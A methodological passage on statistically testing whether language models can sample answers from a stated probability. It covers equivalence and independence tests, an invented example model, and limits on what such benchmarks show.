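An *equivalence test* avoids both problems by requiring evidence that the error is small. The evaluator first chooses the largest acceptable error, such as 5 percentage points. The model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its share of "yes" lies between 65% and 75%. This is the same as testing at the 5% level whether the true share is above 65% and, separately, whether it is below 75%.

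Suppose a model outputs "yes" in 14 of 20 calls, exactly the right proportion. Its 90% interval runs from about 53% to 87%, so it doesn't pass. Even 100 calls are too few for any model to pass near this target, because the interval is about 15 points wide. After 1,000 calls, a model passes if its observed share is between about 67.5% and 72.6%, and a perfect sampler has a 93% chance of landing there. The model that outputs "yes" 69.5% of the time passes easily with 100,000 calls, since its interval extends only a quarter of a point either way.

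The right margin depends on the claim being tested. If an opponent can exploit small biases, 5 points may be too wide. If the claim is only that a model responds to the stated proportion at all, the margin must be narrow enough to rule out strategies that ignore the proportion. A 5-point margin does this at 70/30 but not at 97/3, where a model that always outputs "yes" is off by only 3 points. Extreme targets therefore need a smaller margin.

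For three or more possible answers, the evaluator can set the margin at a total variation distance of 0.05 and require the upper end of the confidence interval for the measured distance to fall below it. The calculation has to correct for sampling error, as Arabi and colleagues did.

### Checking whether the draws are independent

The chi-square and equivalence tests ignore the order of the answers. A model that fills a list of 100 by repeating "yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes" would give exactly 70 yeses and pass both tests.

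Counting *runs*, which are unbroken stretches of the same answer, reveals the pattern. The expected number of runs in independent draws is:

2 × yeses × noes / total + 1 = 2 × 70 × 30 / 100 + 1 = 43

The standard deviation of the number of runs is about 4, so a count below 35 or above 51 would be suspicious. The repeating pattern has 61 runs, and a list of 70 yeses followed by 30 noes has two.

A test can also compare successive answers directly. In independent draws at 70%, "yes" should follow a "yes" 70% of the time and should follow a "no" equally often. In the repeating pattern, "yes" follows "yes" about 57% of the time and follows "no" every time. The difference between the two rates, −0.43, is the correlation between successive answers. With 100 draws, a correlation beyond about 0.2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Comparing answers that are further apart is also useful,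 because Neuringer's students still had patterns there.

The third check is how much the totals vary. If an evaluator divides 500 draws into 50 groups of ten, the number of yeses per group should have a standard deviation of about 1.45, usually falling between 1.2 and 1.7 by chance. A model that answers "yes" exactly seven times in every group has a standard deviation of 0. One that gives the same answer ten times within each group has a standard deviation of about 4.6, even if it picks "yes" for 70% of the groups.

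Independent calls should pass these checks because no call has access to another's answer, but the surrounding software can cause failures. A service might return a stored reply to a repeated prompt or switch between versions of a model, and a code tool might start from the same seed each time. If one version answers "yes" 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each handles half of the groups, the overall share of "yes" answers is 70%, but the standard deviation of the group totals is about 2.4. Recording the time of every call makes such problems easier to find.

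### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests an invented model, Q, using the claim and thresholds above. Q answers 74 of 80 explanation questions correctly, 77 of 80 calculations and 78 of 80 conversions, but only 52 of 80 recognition questions. The next table gives Q's results for the draws, with 1,000 independent calls in each condition.

| Condition | Q's share of "yes" or its equivalent |
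|---|---|
| Plain instruction, 70% yes | 94% |
| Percentages swapped, 30% yes | 5% |
| No probabilities in the prompt | 81% |
| Invented words in place of "yes" and "no" | 92% |
| Prompt states that the test will score frequencies over many calls | 77% |
| Reasoning on | 96% |
| Code tool on | 70% |

Q misses this target by 24 points after the plain instruction, so the second half of the claim holds here. Q's answers clearly depend on the percentages, since swapping them reverses the answers. Using invented words hardly changes the result, so associations with "yes" aren't the main cause. Reasoning doesn't help either.

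The clearer prompt removes 17 of the 24 points, which suggests that Q had partly misread the request. Q still doesn't pass the equivalence test, because the 90% interval around 77% extends to about 79%. It may still have trouble setting its token probabilities, or it may not have fully understood the clearer prompt. Its accurate draws with the code tool don't help decide between these explanations, because the random choice came from the generator.

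The first half of the claim fails because Q scored 65% on recognition, and the 95% interval, from 54% to 75%, is entirely below the 80% threshold. The evaluator can't drop this task now just because the other three went well.

The errors suggest a narrower conclusion, since in 25 of the 28 Q chose the record with the repeating pattern. Q can calculate with a probability and turn it into a rule, but it may not realise that independent draws shouldn't follow a fixed pattern. Alternatively, it may have counted the yeses and never looked at their order. The evaluator could test this with new records and an explicit reminder to consider the order. If Q then succeeds, it had probably overlooked the order. If it still chooses the pattern, the case for a gap in its understanding is stronger. Either way, the evidence about understanding comes from the recognition task, and Q's long run of yeses adds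 little.

### Remaining weaknesses

The questions about probability resemble textbook exercises, so a model may have learned how to answer them without understanding much. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and generating new ones by program. A model then can't rely on remembered answers, but it may still recognise a familiar type of question. Pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as those about tickets from a machine and from a box, are harder to answer correctly just by recognising the type.

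Developers can also train models on 70/30 instructions once they know that evaluators use them. A later model's success at producing draws might then reflect that training more than any change in how it understands probability.

Unequal difficulty is a more serious problem. Jang and colleagues say that current models find it easier to describe a distribution than to draw from it, and they treat this difference as their finding. That is reasonable for choosing the better way to simulate a survey. But a pupil who can add but can't do long division may just need to learn more arithmetic, rather than lack a separate ability. Likewise, a model could describe distributions correctly and fail to draw from them because both tasks depend on one ability and drawing demands more of it.

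Comparing models can help, because if one model calculates well but draws samples badly and another does the reverse, a single scale of difficulty can't explain both results. Qwen3.5 2B scored higher than GPT-5.4 on UnpredictaBench, which could be half of such a result, but both models would also need to take the calculation and recognition tasks.

Another approach is to check whether the two kinds of error are correlated within one model. Across 100 survey questions, Jang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.008) between GPT-4o's error when it described the population's answers and its error when it simulated respondents. This fits the view that the tasks depend on different abilities. But a model that nearly always repeats one answer when simulating respondents will have a large error whenever people's opinions are divided, however much it knows about them, so this repetition could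 hide a connection between the tasks.

Correlations across many models can also make separate abilities look related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that the "abilities" standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores often reflect little more than model size. If larger models did better at both explaining and drawing, the two scores would rise together even if the abilities had nothing else in common.

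The scores also have no common unit. Q got 96% of the calculations right and missed the 70/30 target by 24 points, but no formula can establish how much better it is at calculating than at drawing. Even if the evaluator rescaled both scores so that 0 meant ignoring the probability and 1 meant perfect performance, 0.5 on one task wouldn't represent the same amount of ability as 0.5 on the other. It is safer to compare scores within a task, such as those for Q's draws before and after the clearer prompt.

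Even within a task, identical prompts don't guarantee a fair comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper about testing models' resistance to attack, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. One model may misread a wording that another reads correctly. The International Network advises keeping the scoring the same but allowing different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. For the draws, the evaluator should therefore report both the result of the plain instruction, which is what most users would get, and the best result from a fixed set of rewordings. The evaluator should choose the best wording on one set of targets and measure it on another, because picking the best of many noisy results overstates performance.

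A good result on all five tasks would not show how the model handles chance in practical work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that predicting performance in practice from a benchmark result requires further evidence, even when the claim about the model's ability is well supported. A model that calculates a 30% risk correctly when asked might still ignore it while planning a delivery route, so the evaluator would have to test the planning as well.
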